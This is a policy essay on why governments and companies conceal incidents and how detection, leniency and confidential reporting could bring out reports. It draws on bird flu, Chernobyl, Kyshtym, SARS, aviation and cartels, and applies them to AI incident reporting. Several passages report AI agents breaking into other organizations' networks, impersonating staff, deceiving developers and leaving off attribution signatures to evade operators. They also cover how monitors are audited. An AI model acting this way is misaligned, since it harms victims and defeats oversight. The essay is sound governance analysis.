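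Polinsky and Shavell conclude that mandatory disclosure is better than voluntary disclosure for information companies already have. Which rule does more good overall depends on how much testing mandatory disclosure discourages. If companies must pay for all the harm their products do, the two rules work equally well, because a company can't save money by hiding a danger.

Malani and Laxminarayan make a similar argument about countries. In their model, a country that expects heavier sanctions after a report spends less on looking for disease, even if it will report everything it finds. Suppose a country has a one in five chance of an outbreak, and finding the outbreak and getting help would save it 600. If it spends *x* on surveillance, its chance of detecting an outbreak is √*x*/10. With sanctions of 100, it does best by spending 25, which gives it a 50 percent chance of detection. With sanctions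 of 300, it does best by spending 9, and the chance falls to 30 percent. The rest of the world then hears about fewer outbreaks, even though the country conceals nothing.

### Bird flu on dairy farms

In 2024, some American dairy farmers refused to test their cows for H5N1 bird flu because they feared quarantines and lost income, according to veterinarians. The US Department of Agriculture had first confirmed the virus in dairy cows that March. From late April, it required farmers to test milking cows before moving them to another state, and laboratories had to report positive results. Herds that tested positive could not send cows across state lines for at least 30 days. Farmers who kept their cows in one state had no federal duty to test, so they were the ones who could refuse.

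The government had confirmed infections in about three dozen herds by late April, when the Food and Drug Administration found traces of the virus in roughly one in five samples of milk from shops. This strongly suggested that the official count was too low, although it did not mean that a fifth of herds were infected, because dairies mix milk from many farms. People also went untested. A federal study of 115 dairy workers in Michigan and Colorado found signs of recent infection in eight. In 2025, health workers reported that some immigrant farmworkers avoided tests for fear of deportation.

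Colorado ordered weekly tests of dairy farms' milk tanks in July 2024, and in December the U.S. Department of Agriculture ordered national raw milk testing. Much of the national sampling took place at processing plants, so it depended less on whether farmers wanted to know. In January 2025, the national testing led investigators to a second type of the virus in Nevada herds.

The milk tests show that farmers missed infections, but they don't show why. Some cows had mild symptoms, and testing took time and money, which may be part of the reason. But farmers also said they feared quarantine, which fits the model well. The roles were reversed in the 2004 mad cow dispute, when a beef company wanted to test for the disease and the government refused to let it.

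### Not looking for AI incidents

California's law creates a similar incentive. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the state emergency office's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A developer that makes no assessment therefore has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on risk assessments and the law sets no minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to skip them or do them less carefully. The 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents also starts at discovery, so it never starts for an incident that nobody finds.

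Deleting records has the same effect as not looking. A company that keeps its agents' logs for only 30 days cannot discover a break-in that happened two months ago. It may have honest reasons for deleting them, such as storage costs and privacy, so an outsider would struggle to prove a bad motive.

Companies could have found more incidents in 2026 by looking earlier. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. This does not prove that they had avoided looking, since they also learned from the breach what to look for. OpenAI's own case is harder to judge. According to Mission Local, the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, but METR and Redwood Research could examine only June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI had responded.

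Developers also have stronger reasons to test than dairy farmers do. They need evaluations to improve their models and convince customers, and an agent that breaks into other companies might damage its developer's systems too. The argument about strategic ignorance therefore applies best to work that mostly produces bad news, such as searching old logs for break-ins or closely monitoring models that only employees use.

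### Making ignorance more costly

A duty to test removes the advantage of not knowing, as milk sampling did. For AI, lawmakers could require a minimum set of evaluations before internal use, continuous monitoring of agents, and logs kept for a fixed period. The federal guidance already recommends monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work and retaining evidence. The EU's AI Act partly does this by requiring developers of the most powerful models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But that duty covers only incidents that meet the disputed definition.

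A company can still meet such a duty with weak tests. Outside auditors could check for weak tests, for example by having an agent deliberately break a rule in a closed environment and seeing whether the company's monitors detect it. Fischer and Presta report that in September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised controls and audits in an accord with the White House.

Governments could also punish companies for not reporting what they should have known, as American consumer product rules do. A company must report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. If it is unsure, it normally has up to ten working days to investigate, and regulators treat it as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking reasonable care. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain what it did about the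 irregular activity in May.

Malani and Laxminarayan's model supports this approach in principle. They consider a penalty for any country that suffers an epidemic without first reporting an outbreak, whether or not it knew of one. In the example above, a penalty that adds 200 to the expected loss from an undetected outbreak would cancel the effect of the heavier sanctions and raise spending from 9 back to 25. But Malani and Laxminarayan doubt that other states would punish a country in the middle of an epidemic. The penalty would also fall on countries that had looked carefully and found nothing, which a "should have known" standard avoids by excusing those that took reasonable care.

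Courts and regulators can apply that standard to a company because they can demand its records and compare it with its competitors. It would work much less well between governments. The United States could hardly prove what Chinese officials should have known about a laboratory that American inspectors have never entered, and China would have the same problem with an American laboratory.

Requiring companies to report near misses would reveal weaknesses before they do harm, and it would leave less room to argue about whether harm was serious enough to report. But on its own, this requirement could make strategic ignorance worse. Near misses are even easier to overlook than incidents because there is no victim to complain, and a company that must report every one it finds has more reason not to look. Lawmakers who add near misses to a reporting law therefore also need to require monitoring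 and record-keeping.

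## Can outsiders detect what a state conceals?

Independent detection is the discovery of an event by anyone other than the state or company that would have to report it. It raises *p*, the chance of exposure in the reporting threshold, and does not require the government's cooperation.

Exposure takes four steps. The event has to leave a trace that the government does not control, and someone has to record the trace, work out where it came from, and tell others. Suppose the chances of these steps are 90, 80, 70 and 50 percent, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Then *p*, the chance of exposure, is about 25 percent. The threshold in the earlier example was 47 percent, so the government stays silent. If outsiders who knew the truth always spoke, *p* would be about 50 percent and the government would report.

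### How Sweden found Chernobyl

On the morning of April 28, 1986, radiation monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactivity on workers' shoes. Managers suspected a leak at their own plant and sent away about 800 people, according to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. Staff at Studsvik, a research center about 200 kilometers down the coast, also found radioactivity and thought it came from one of their laboratories, Forsmark's radiology supervisor recalls in an account published by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy.

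The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how scientists traced the radioactive material to the Soviet Union. At 12:15 p.m. the Swedish defense research institute heard about Forsmark. The institute ran a network of air samplers built to check compliance with nuclear test bans, and its scientists analyzed a filter from Stockholm. The ratios between radioactive isotopes showed that the material came from a reactor accident. Cesium-134, for example, builds up in a working reactor, while a bomb produces almost none. Weather data showed that the air had come from Latvia or Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, which ruled out every Swedish reactor and left several Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. The scientists reported this at about 1 p.m.

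Sweden could have learned of the Chernobyl accident an evening earlier than it did. Snihs writes in *Contamination and Radiation Exposure* (1996) that a monitoring station on the island of Öland registered the cloud on April 27, but nobody alerted the radiation institute, and this delayed the emergency response by more than 12 hours. In Finland, nobody looked at that day's readings because civil servants were on strike. The CIA learned of the accident only on April 28, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement, according to the National Security Archive.

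### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, laboratories across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. The levels were harmless, but the cloud covered most of the continent. The laboratories shared their readings through an informal network called the Ring of Five. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) combined the measurements with weather data and concluded that the release had probably happened in the southern Urals. Mayak, the site of the 1957 explosion, is in that region.

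A damaged reactor would have released many radioactive substances, but the filters had caught almost none besides ruthenium. The researchers estimated that the fuel it came from had left its reactor about two years earlier. They inferred an accident at a late stage of reprocessing, the process of dissolving used fuel to recover materials from it.

Russia's weather service acknowledged in November that it had measured very high ruthenium levels near Mayak. Rosatom, which owns the plant, denied any accident there, and Russian officials suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere. The IAEA found no satellite that matched this explanation, and no government has admitted to the release.

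Here the chance of detection was close to one, and Russia still did not confess. One reason may be that exposure did Russia little damage, since nobody in Europe was in danger and other states imposed no serious penalty. A high *p* has little effect if a government loses almost nothing by being caught. But the case also shows the value of instruments abroad. After the Nyonoksa explosion two years later, several monitoring stations inside Russia stopped sending data. Russian operators could not have made the European laboratories do the same.

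### Deer, lakes and the Kyshtym explosion

Some traces of a concealed accident last for decades. In November 1976 the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned an explosion of buried nuclear waste in the Urals in *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), a magazine article about dissident scientists. He gave the wrong year for the explosion. Sir John Hill, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "rubbish," as Patterson (1979) recounts in a review of the book Medvedev wrote in reply.

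Medvedev had no secret documents, so he used Soviet ecology journals. From the late 1960s, censors let scientists publish research on plants and animals in the contaminated zone, as long as they disguised where they had worked and described the contamination as experimental. Medvedev looked for details that did not fit an experiment, and found that the contamination covered whole lakes and forests and was far heavier than any responsible scientist would have caused on purpose. The species and landscapes pointed to the area around Mayak.

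Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee repeated the exercise. Stanley Auerbach explained their reasoning to American nuclear regulators in May 1979, according to the transcript in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979). One clue was the 21 contaminated deer that Soviet researchers had collected. Deer roam widely, and these were presumably part of a larger population, so the contaminated zone had to be large. Three lakes in the papers covered from about 4.5 to 20 square kilometers each, far too big for anyone to have contaminated as an experiment.

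Auerbach's team still doubted Medvedev's explanation of the cause. The papers reported over 100 times as much strontium-90 as cesium-137, but fresh nuclear waste contains similar amounts of both, so the team thought an explosion of stored waste was ruled out. A year later it had changed its mind. *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1980) traced the contamination to an accidental release, and The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'* reports that the team now considered a chemical explosion of high-level waste the most likely cause.

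That was right, but other American scientists had argued in *Science* in 1979 that such an explosion was "most improbable" (quoted in *Soviet nuclear disasters*, a 2019 post on the blog Understanding Society). In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, Soran and Stillman (1982) agreed that a contaminated area existed but blamed acid rain, radioactive gases and years of dumping in the Techa River. The Soviet Union settled the dispute in 1989 by admitting the explosion.

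Outsiders established the location about a decade before they could agree on the cause. This matters for the decision to conceal, because a government can still deny a specific failure after its neighbors have proved that something happened, as the Soviet government did for years over the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

### Rumors of disease

Outsiders can detect outbreaks in a different way, because patients and their relatives talk. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which searches news reports for signs of outbreaks, found Chinese accounts of a respiratory illness in late November 2002 and passed them to the WHO, which asked Beijing about them in December. But the reports looked much like news of ordinary winter influenza and led to little action. Tsai and colleagues note that the unofficial alert service ProMED-mail published a question about an outbreak in Guangzhou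 on February 10, 2003, one day before the official SARS report.

Detection was much faster in 2019. Wuhan's order to hospitals leaked on December 30, and two alert services outside China, HealthMap and ProMED-mail, had published warnings by the end of that night, US time. HealthMap's software rated the event only three out of five for seriousness. A Canadian government review later found that GPHIN had also spotted the news and promptly told Canadian officials. But it did not alert its foreign subscribers, to whom it had sent no alerts since May 2019.

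Several studies have measured how far official reports lag behind informal ones such as news stories. *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity* (Bahk, Scales and colleagues, 2015) lists the earlier results alongside its own.

| Study | Outbreaks from | Lag of official reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1996–2006 | 16 days |
| Mondor and colleagues | 1996–2009 | 10 days |
| Tsai and colleagues | 2003–2009 | 4.09 days |
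| Bahk and colleagues | June–December 2012 | 1.26 days |

The trend is probably real, but the figures exaggerate it. Some of the studies timed the WHO's announcements, while Bahk and colleagues counted reports on any government website or social media account, which can appear much sooner. Informal sources reported first in 70 percent of the 111 outbreaks they examined. In 61 percent, the first official and informal reports contained the same information. When the official report contained more, it typically came almost a week later, which suggests that officials used some of the delay to get better information. The lag was not significantly longer for more severe diseases, although governments have more reason to hide them.

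This evidence doesn't show how well informal sources expose concealment. Bahk and colleagues began with 170 outbreaks that officials had reported, then looked for informal reports of the same events. Informal sources missed 59 (35 percent) of them, even though nobody was hiding them. Informal services also get some of their news from official ones. Tsai and colleagues had to discard nearly a quarter of their matched reports because ProMED-mail had taken the news from the WHO.

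### When the detector stays silent

The CIA had reports of a nuclear accident in the Urals long before Medvedev's article. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* reproduces some of them. A March 1959 report describes an accident at a plant near Kasli in the winter of 1957. Milk and meat shops in a nearby city had closed, and residents were angry that a few leading citizens wore radiation counters that nobody else could get. Another source told the CIA that an explosion had wrecked part of the plant at Kyshtym in March 1958, but could not say whether it was nuclear or chemical.

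The CIA released these reports in November 1977 to Critical Mass, an American group campaigning on nuclear safety. The group accused the agency of hiding the accident for almost 20 years, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. Rabl (2012) writes in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* that the documents stayed secret to protect the nuclear industry's image and avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium plant.

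The CIA gave other reasons in its 1977 letter to Critical Mass, citing classification, the protection of intelligence sources and methods, and personal privacy. It blacked out parts of 11 documents and withheld 15 completely. Agencies routinely cite such reasons, but they are plausible here because details about shops and queues might have helped the KGB identify an informant.

The best evidence for a political motive is an internal CIA memo, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978). Advisers had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated press stories. The memo recommended against it because Americans were arguing intensely about nuclear safety and waste storage, and the CIA might "get caught in the middle."

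This shows that the American nuclear debate influenced the decision, but not that the CIA was protecting the industry. The proposed account would have been reassuring, so an agency that wanted to help the industry had a reason to publish it. The memo also calls a massive explosion of stored waste "a scientifically incredible event," so its author was not hiding an explosion he believed had happened. And a memo from 1978 is weak evidence about why the agency said nothing in 1959. The simplest reading is that the CIA first protected its sources and later avoided a controversy, and that the industry benefited in both cases.

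The silence still had consequences. In January 1978 the Department of Energy told a congressman that it had known of the reported accident for some time and could not conceive of a credible accident caused by exploding waste. The United States was storing similar waste in steel tanks at Hanford. A fuller investigation of the early reports might have made American engineers less confident.

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson give two reasons why governments often keep quiet about other states' violations. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they argue that states often want to expose a violation but fear revealing how they found out. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), they argue that publicity can weaken a rule, because states that hear of one violation may expect others and stop complying themselves.

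A confidential recipient can solve the first problem. Carnegie and Carson studied the IAEA, which became better at protecting secret intelligence in the 1990s. Using data on the intelligence states gave the agency and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation, they found that better protection led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Much else changed after the Cold War, so both changes may have had other causes too. The arrangement also gives influence to the states with the best spies, since they choose which violations to pass on.

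A confidential channel works less well for accidents than for weapons programs. Inspectors can act on a secret tip about a hidden facility without telling the public, but people downwind of a burning reactor need to know about it. The channel helps them only if the recipient can confirm the tip by other means and then publish a warning.

### What traces would an AI event leave?

How much outsiders can see of an AI event depends mostly on whether the system acts on anyone else's computers. AI systems emit nothing like the radioactive cloud that can reveal a nuclear accident to other countries.

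| Where the system acts | Possible traces | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Other organizations' networks | Break-ins, altered files, unusual traffic | Victims, security companies, researchers |
| Rented cloud computers | New accounts, unexplained use of processors | The cloud provider |
| Public websites and inboxes | False forms, messages or tips | Whoever receives them |
| The developer's own isolated computers | Perhaps nothing | Employees, spies |

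The incidents of 2026 that outsiders discovered left traces beyond the developer's own systems. An agent that deceived its developer inside a closed laboratory might leave none, however dangerous it was. If the developer shut down a large data center in response, satellite images or electricity use might reveal the shutdown, but not the reason for it. Foreign researchers might later notice odd details in published papers, as Medvedev did, but far too late for a warning.

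Even a visible break-in does not reveal which agent was responsible. Swedish scientists could tell a reactor from a bomb because each produces a known mixture of isotopes. Network traffic has no comparable fixed pattern, and different companies' agents may use the same tools. To provide the better tracing GovAI calls for, every agent could sign its requests cryptographically, so that a victim could look up the company responsible. This would work best for agents that stray by accident. An agent trying to evade its operator could leave the signature off, and so could anyone running a downloaded model. Websites could refuse unsigned agents only if they could recognize them as agents.

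Logs kept by victims and cloud providers are valuable because the developer cannot edit them. But these logs can also be deleted before anyone checks them, so governments could extend the record-keeping rules proposed for developers to large cloud providers. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, which would let outsiders compare the developer's records with these logs.

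Employees are the most likely source of information about an event inside a laboratory. They can reveal the event and also explain its cause, which a sensor abroad can't do. But an engineer on a secret military project who warns a foreign government may be prosecuted for espionage, in a democracy as well as in China. An engineer who went to the press instead, as Jiang Yanyong did over SARS, would find it harder to prove the story.

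Intelligence agencies might learn of such an event by intercepting messages or recruiting an insider. They would then have to decide whether to disclose it, as the CIA did over Kyshtym. An American agency that had broken into a Chinese laboratory's network would probably keep quiet about an accident there, because a warning could lead China to find the breach and close it. The incident channel between the two countries does not solve this, since the warning would go to the government that the agency is spying on. The IAEA has inspectors and can protect the intelligence that states give it. No international body for AI has both, so a state with evidence of another's accident has no established place to take it in confidence.

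Several independent detectors would partly make up for the silence of any one of them. If three outsiders each have a 25 percent chance of exposing an event, the chance that at least one will is about 58 percent, which is above the earlier threshold. The gain shrinks if all three rely on the same cloud provider's logs or the same informant. For an accident that never leaves an isolated laboratory, *p* may be close to zero, and a government will then report the accident only if it expects to benefit on balance.

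## Do leniency and confidentiality bring out more reports?

When outsiders cannot detect an event, they learn of it only if someone involved reports it. Authorities can make reporting less risky by offering leniency, which means reducing or waiving punishment for those who report their own failures. They can also keep the reporter's name, or the whole report, confidential. Pilots and price-fixing companies have reported in large numbers on such terms, and a few governments have confessed to secret nuclear work and faced only light penalties.

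### Confidential reports in aviation

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but nobody else. That December a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a confidential reporting program the next spring. Many pilots did not want to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA, the space agency, to receive the reports instead. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has removed identities from reports since 1976. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and address. Two analysts screen the report within five working days and may call the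 reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. It deletes other identifying details, puts selected reports in a public database and destroys the originals.

Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency does not use these reports to punish anyone. It may still learn of the same mistake from another source. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if:

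- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the past five years
- the pilot can prove, usually with the returned strip, that he or she reported within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she learned or should have learned of it.

When a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so the protection covers honest mistakes that ended without an accident.

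NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023, when the total passed two million. People evidently trust the system, but the number of reports isn't a direct measure of candor. It depends partly on how much people fly, and it fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. Online forms have also made reporting easier, and some pilots report mainly to protect their licenses. The numbers don't show that the system made flying safer either. Accidents became rarer over these decades, but aircraft, collision warnings and training also improved, and nobody can observe how the same airlines would have done without the ASRS.

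NASA's use of the reports is better evidence. By the end of 2023 it had sent 7,436 safety alerts to airports, the FAA and others, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an X that marked pavement closed to aircraft. But NASA chose this example itself, and it cannot order anyone to fix a hazard.

The share of events that people report would also be more informative than the number of reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. But pilots have little to fear from reporting that they hit a bird, so this is weak evidence about the effect of immunity. Voluntary reporting has worked less well in American health care. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*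 (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that it missed incidents there and produced data that researchers could not compare.

### Leniency for cartels

In August 1993 the US Justice Department rewrote its leniency program for cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. The old program had attracted few confessions. Under the new one, the first company to confess before an investigation begins automatically escapes criminal prosecution, along with employees who cooperate. Companies that come forward later can get only reduced penalties. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

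Suppose two companies would each pay a fine of 100 if convicted, and the authorities have a 10 percent chance of convicting them if neither confesses. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows their expected losses.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A loses 10, B loses 10 | A loses 100, B loses 0 |
| A confesses | A loses 0, B loses 100 | A loses 50, B loses 50 |

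Company A loses less by confessing, whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore confess and lose 50 each, although they would have lost only 10 each by staying silent. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Without leniency, a company that confessed would lose 100 for certain, so neither would confess.

The table leaves out the cartel's continuing profits. If these are worth another 30 to each company, mutual silence is worth 20, and a company gains by confessing only if it sees more than about a 29 percent chance that the other will confess. If the chance of conviction without a confession rose to 40 percent, each company would again do better by confessing, whatever the other did. Leniency thus depends on companies already fearing that investigators could convict them without a confession.

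The effect is hard to measure because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) addresses this problem by modeling how cartels form and how authorities find them. In an invented example, 20 cartels form each year and the authorities find a fifth of the 100 that exist, or 20 a year. If a reform doubles the share they find, discoveries rise to 40 in the first year. If the reform also halves the number of new cartels, discoveries eventually settle at 10 a year. With better detection alone, discoveries would surge and then return to 20 a year, while with deterrence alone they would decline without a surge.

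Miller tested his model on all federal cartel charges issued over 20 years. Discoveries rose soon after the 1993 reform and then fell below their earlier level, which fits both better detection and stronger deterrence.

This is good evidence, but it comes from the timing of one reform in one country. American cartel fines also grew much larger in the 1990s, which could have deterred cartels without any leniency. Steffen Brenner found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 program made collusion harder, but his data end in 2003, too soon to show much about an important revision in 2002. In laboratory experiments, leniency has generally reduced the number of cartels, but in some, the cartels that still formed charged higher prices. In theory, confessions could also take up prosecutors' time and leave the cartels that keep quiet safer than before.

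### When a government confesses

South Korea is the best-known case of a state that declared its own minor nuclear violations. In February 2004 it brought into force an agreement that gave IAEA inspectors wider access. That August it declared that scientists at a state institute had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium. It had also acknowledged that researchers separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982. South Korea should have reported both experiments at the time. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

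In November 2004 the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but noted that the quantities were small and that South Korea had cooperated. It did not refer the case to the UN Security Council, and no sanctions followed. In 2008 the agency concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

An opposition group exposed two secret nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002, before Iran had disclosed them. The IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions that December.

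The contrast makes candor look better rewarded than it was. South Korea was an American ally that had made far too little material for a weapon, while Iran was building a large enrichment plant and kept working on it after it was exposed. South Korea was also under some pressure to confess, because inspectors had found traces of plutonium at a site in Seoul years earlier and their new powers would have made the laser work harder to hide.

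Libya is a useful third case because its violations were serious. It renounced a nuclear weapons program in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States and the seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts. The IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its obligations but reported this to the Security Council for information only, and praised its cooperation. Both confessions suggest that other states can respond gently, and that governments are more likely to confess when they expect inspectors to find the evidence anyway.

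Leniency also has drawbacks. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections in 2004, later argued that the agency's board should have found South Korea in noncompliance and that not doing so set a bad precedent. A promise of leniency also doesn't guarantee a government's future security. In 2011 Western air forces helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea cited his fate as a reason not to disarm.

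### Who could race to report an AI incident?

Cartel leniency needs an authority that can credibly punish the members, several parties who know the secret, and a reward for confessing first. These conditions are usually missing when a government hides an AI incident from its rivals. No court can fine it, its rivals do not share the secret, and it gains little by confessing quickly when nobody else is likely to confess. Leniency may not work even when a second government knows the secret. Denmark and the United States both knew about the nuclear weapons in Greenland, and neither would have gained by telling Danish voters first.

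Conditions are better inside a state, because a developer, an outside testing laboratory, a cloud provider and a business customer may all hold evidence of the same event, and a regulator can punish them. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes something close to a race to report. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task, and the agents tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated its staff. Both organizations published their own accounts on the same day. No law required them to publish, and Neely credits each one's certainty that the other would. Both also wanted to look open, and neither faced a heavy penalty, so the case is encouraging but weak evidence of how a developer with billions of dollars at stake would behave.

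Copying the cartel rule exactly would work badly for accidents. Prosecutors may need only one confession to convict a cartel, but investigators of an AI incident need records from every company involved. A regulator could instead protect everyone who reports within a fixed time and give the most generous terms to the first to report.

National governments could make a similar offer to their own officials. After SARS, China threatened local officials with punishment both for hiding cases and for having them. A rule that punished only hiding would make it safer for officials to report honestly. If a hospital, a city and a province all knew of an event, each would also have to worry that another would report it first. The offer would have to come from whoever controls promotions, and officials would have to believe it.

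Other governments cannot start a race to report first, but they can make a government more willing to report by reducing the damage it suffers for doing so, although each can waive only the penalties it controls.

| What other states could forgive | What they could promise | What could undo the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | No new export controls or bans because of a prompt warning | Pressure from voters or lawmakers once they learn of the danger |
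| Liability | To waive the state's own claims and not treat a warning as an admission of fault | Lawsuits by private victims |
| Public blame | To avoid accusations while both sides contain the event | Journalists, opposition politicians and victims |

Narrow promises are easier to keep. The United States could promise China not to use the technical contents of a warning to justify new restrictions, but it could hardly promise that no incident would ever lead to restrictions, since Congress might impose them anyway. Both governments could also agree that leniency covers the event but not a false account of it, so that a state would be worse off sending a dishonest warning than sending none.

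### Safe harbors for AI developers

Most proposals for AI focus on companies. A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions. In September 2026 GovAI recommended small-scale tests of safe harbors to encourage "candid, early reporting." It also wants regulators to check that developers fix what went wrong. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect developers from liability arising from their participation in a reporting system. For a voluntary version, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith.

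The deposit would give a developer something to lose by keeping quiet, even where no law required a report, while a safe harbor would only remove a reason for silence.

American policy has so far been more lenient toward victims of AI attacks than toward developers. In October the White House task force told developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November its members discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The task force then urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity incidents in good faith (Newsroom America, 2026, *Media Monitor*). A law that protects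 companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

Protecting victims makes sense because they can reveal an incident that a developer has missed or hidden, but it does not remove a developer's fear that its own report will help a prosecutor.

How candid companies are also depends on who receives their reports. Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries and found that reporting systems rarely both teach lessons and hold companies accountable, because the threat of fines discourages the candor that learning requires. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. The federal guidance of October 2026 has companies share reports with NIST, the NSA and CISA. NIST, which writes technical standards and does not prosecute, could take the role NASA has in aviation safety reporting. A company with many foreign customers might hesitate to send a frank account to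 the NSA, an intelligence agency.

### Does immunity protect negligence?

Full immunity would remove part of a developer's reason to prevent incidents. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout accuses the industry of trying to escape ordinary law, objecting that AI companies have asked for immunity from laws against collusion and for federal rules that override state laws. Those requests go well beyond protection for incident reports, but a broad safe harbor could draw the same complaint.

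Leniency need not weaken deterrence, however. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can set the penalty for those who report equal to what they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. Suppose the fine for a hidden incident is $100 million and the chance of discovery is 25 percent. A company that stays silent would pay $25 million on average. If the regulator charges $24 million for a reported incident, the company does better by reporting, and it has nearly as much reason as before to prevent the incident.

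By the same calculation, if the chance of discovery is only 1 percent, a company will report only if the penalty for a reported event is below $1 million. The regulator therefore has to offer nearly full immunity for an event that nobody outside an isolated laboratory could detect, and must deter carelessness some other way, such as by inspecting safeguards before anything goes wrong.

Conditions like those in aviation would exclude the worst conduct. A 10-day limit would have denied OpenAI protection over the Medicare breach, which the company reported at least 29 days after finding it. The requirement that a violation be inadvertent is harder to adapt, because by definition nobody orders a control incident. Every one could therefore count as inadvertent, even if the developer had ignored warnings about its safeguards, so a safe harbor for AI would need to exclude recklessness explicitly.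 Regulators could also let victims seek compensation, as American cartel law does, although that law limits how much victims can recover from a company that qualified for leniency and cooperates with them.

### What confidentiality keeps from the public

NASA hides who made a mistake in aviation but publishes much of what happened. That works because a single pilot's report is hard to trace among about 100,000 others each year. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so a useful description of an incident would often identify the developer even without its name. In a channel between the United States and China, the recipient always knows which government sent the report. To protect the sender, the recipient would have to keep the contents secret, and the public would learn much less than it does from aviation reports.

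Pilots also have a personal reason to report hazards, since they could die if nobody fixes them. AI developers partly lack this reason because much of the harm from an AI incident may fall on people outside the company, who cannot protect themselves if they never hear of it.

Regulators can reduce this conflict by separating a warning from the investigation that follows. People at risk need to know quickly which systems are in danger and what to do. An engineer's account of who ignored an alarm is less urgent to them, and it is also the part most useful in a lawsuit. A safe harbor could keep such accounts confidential for a fixed period while requiring the company to warn the people affected at once.

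## Do help and rewards bring earlier warnings?

Leniency reduces what a government loses by reporting, while help increases what it gains. The best evidence on whether help affects reporting comes from meningitis in Africa, where one policy discouraged reporting and a later one encouraged it.

### Meningitis reports from 54 countries

In 1987 meningococcal meningitis, a bacterial infection of the lining of the brain, spread among pilgrims at the Hajj in Mecca. From 1988 Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55, more than many could afford. Enforcement was loose, but officials reportedly concentrated on travelers from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases could therefore expect its pilgrims to face stricter enforcement.

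After a large African epidemic in 1996, the WHO set up a group to supply subsidized vaccine. To get it, a country had to show that weekly cases in the affected districts had passed an epidemic threshold.

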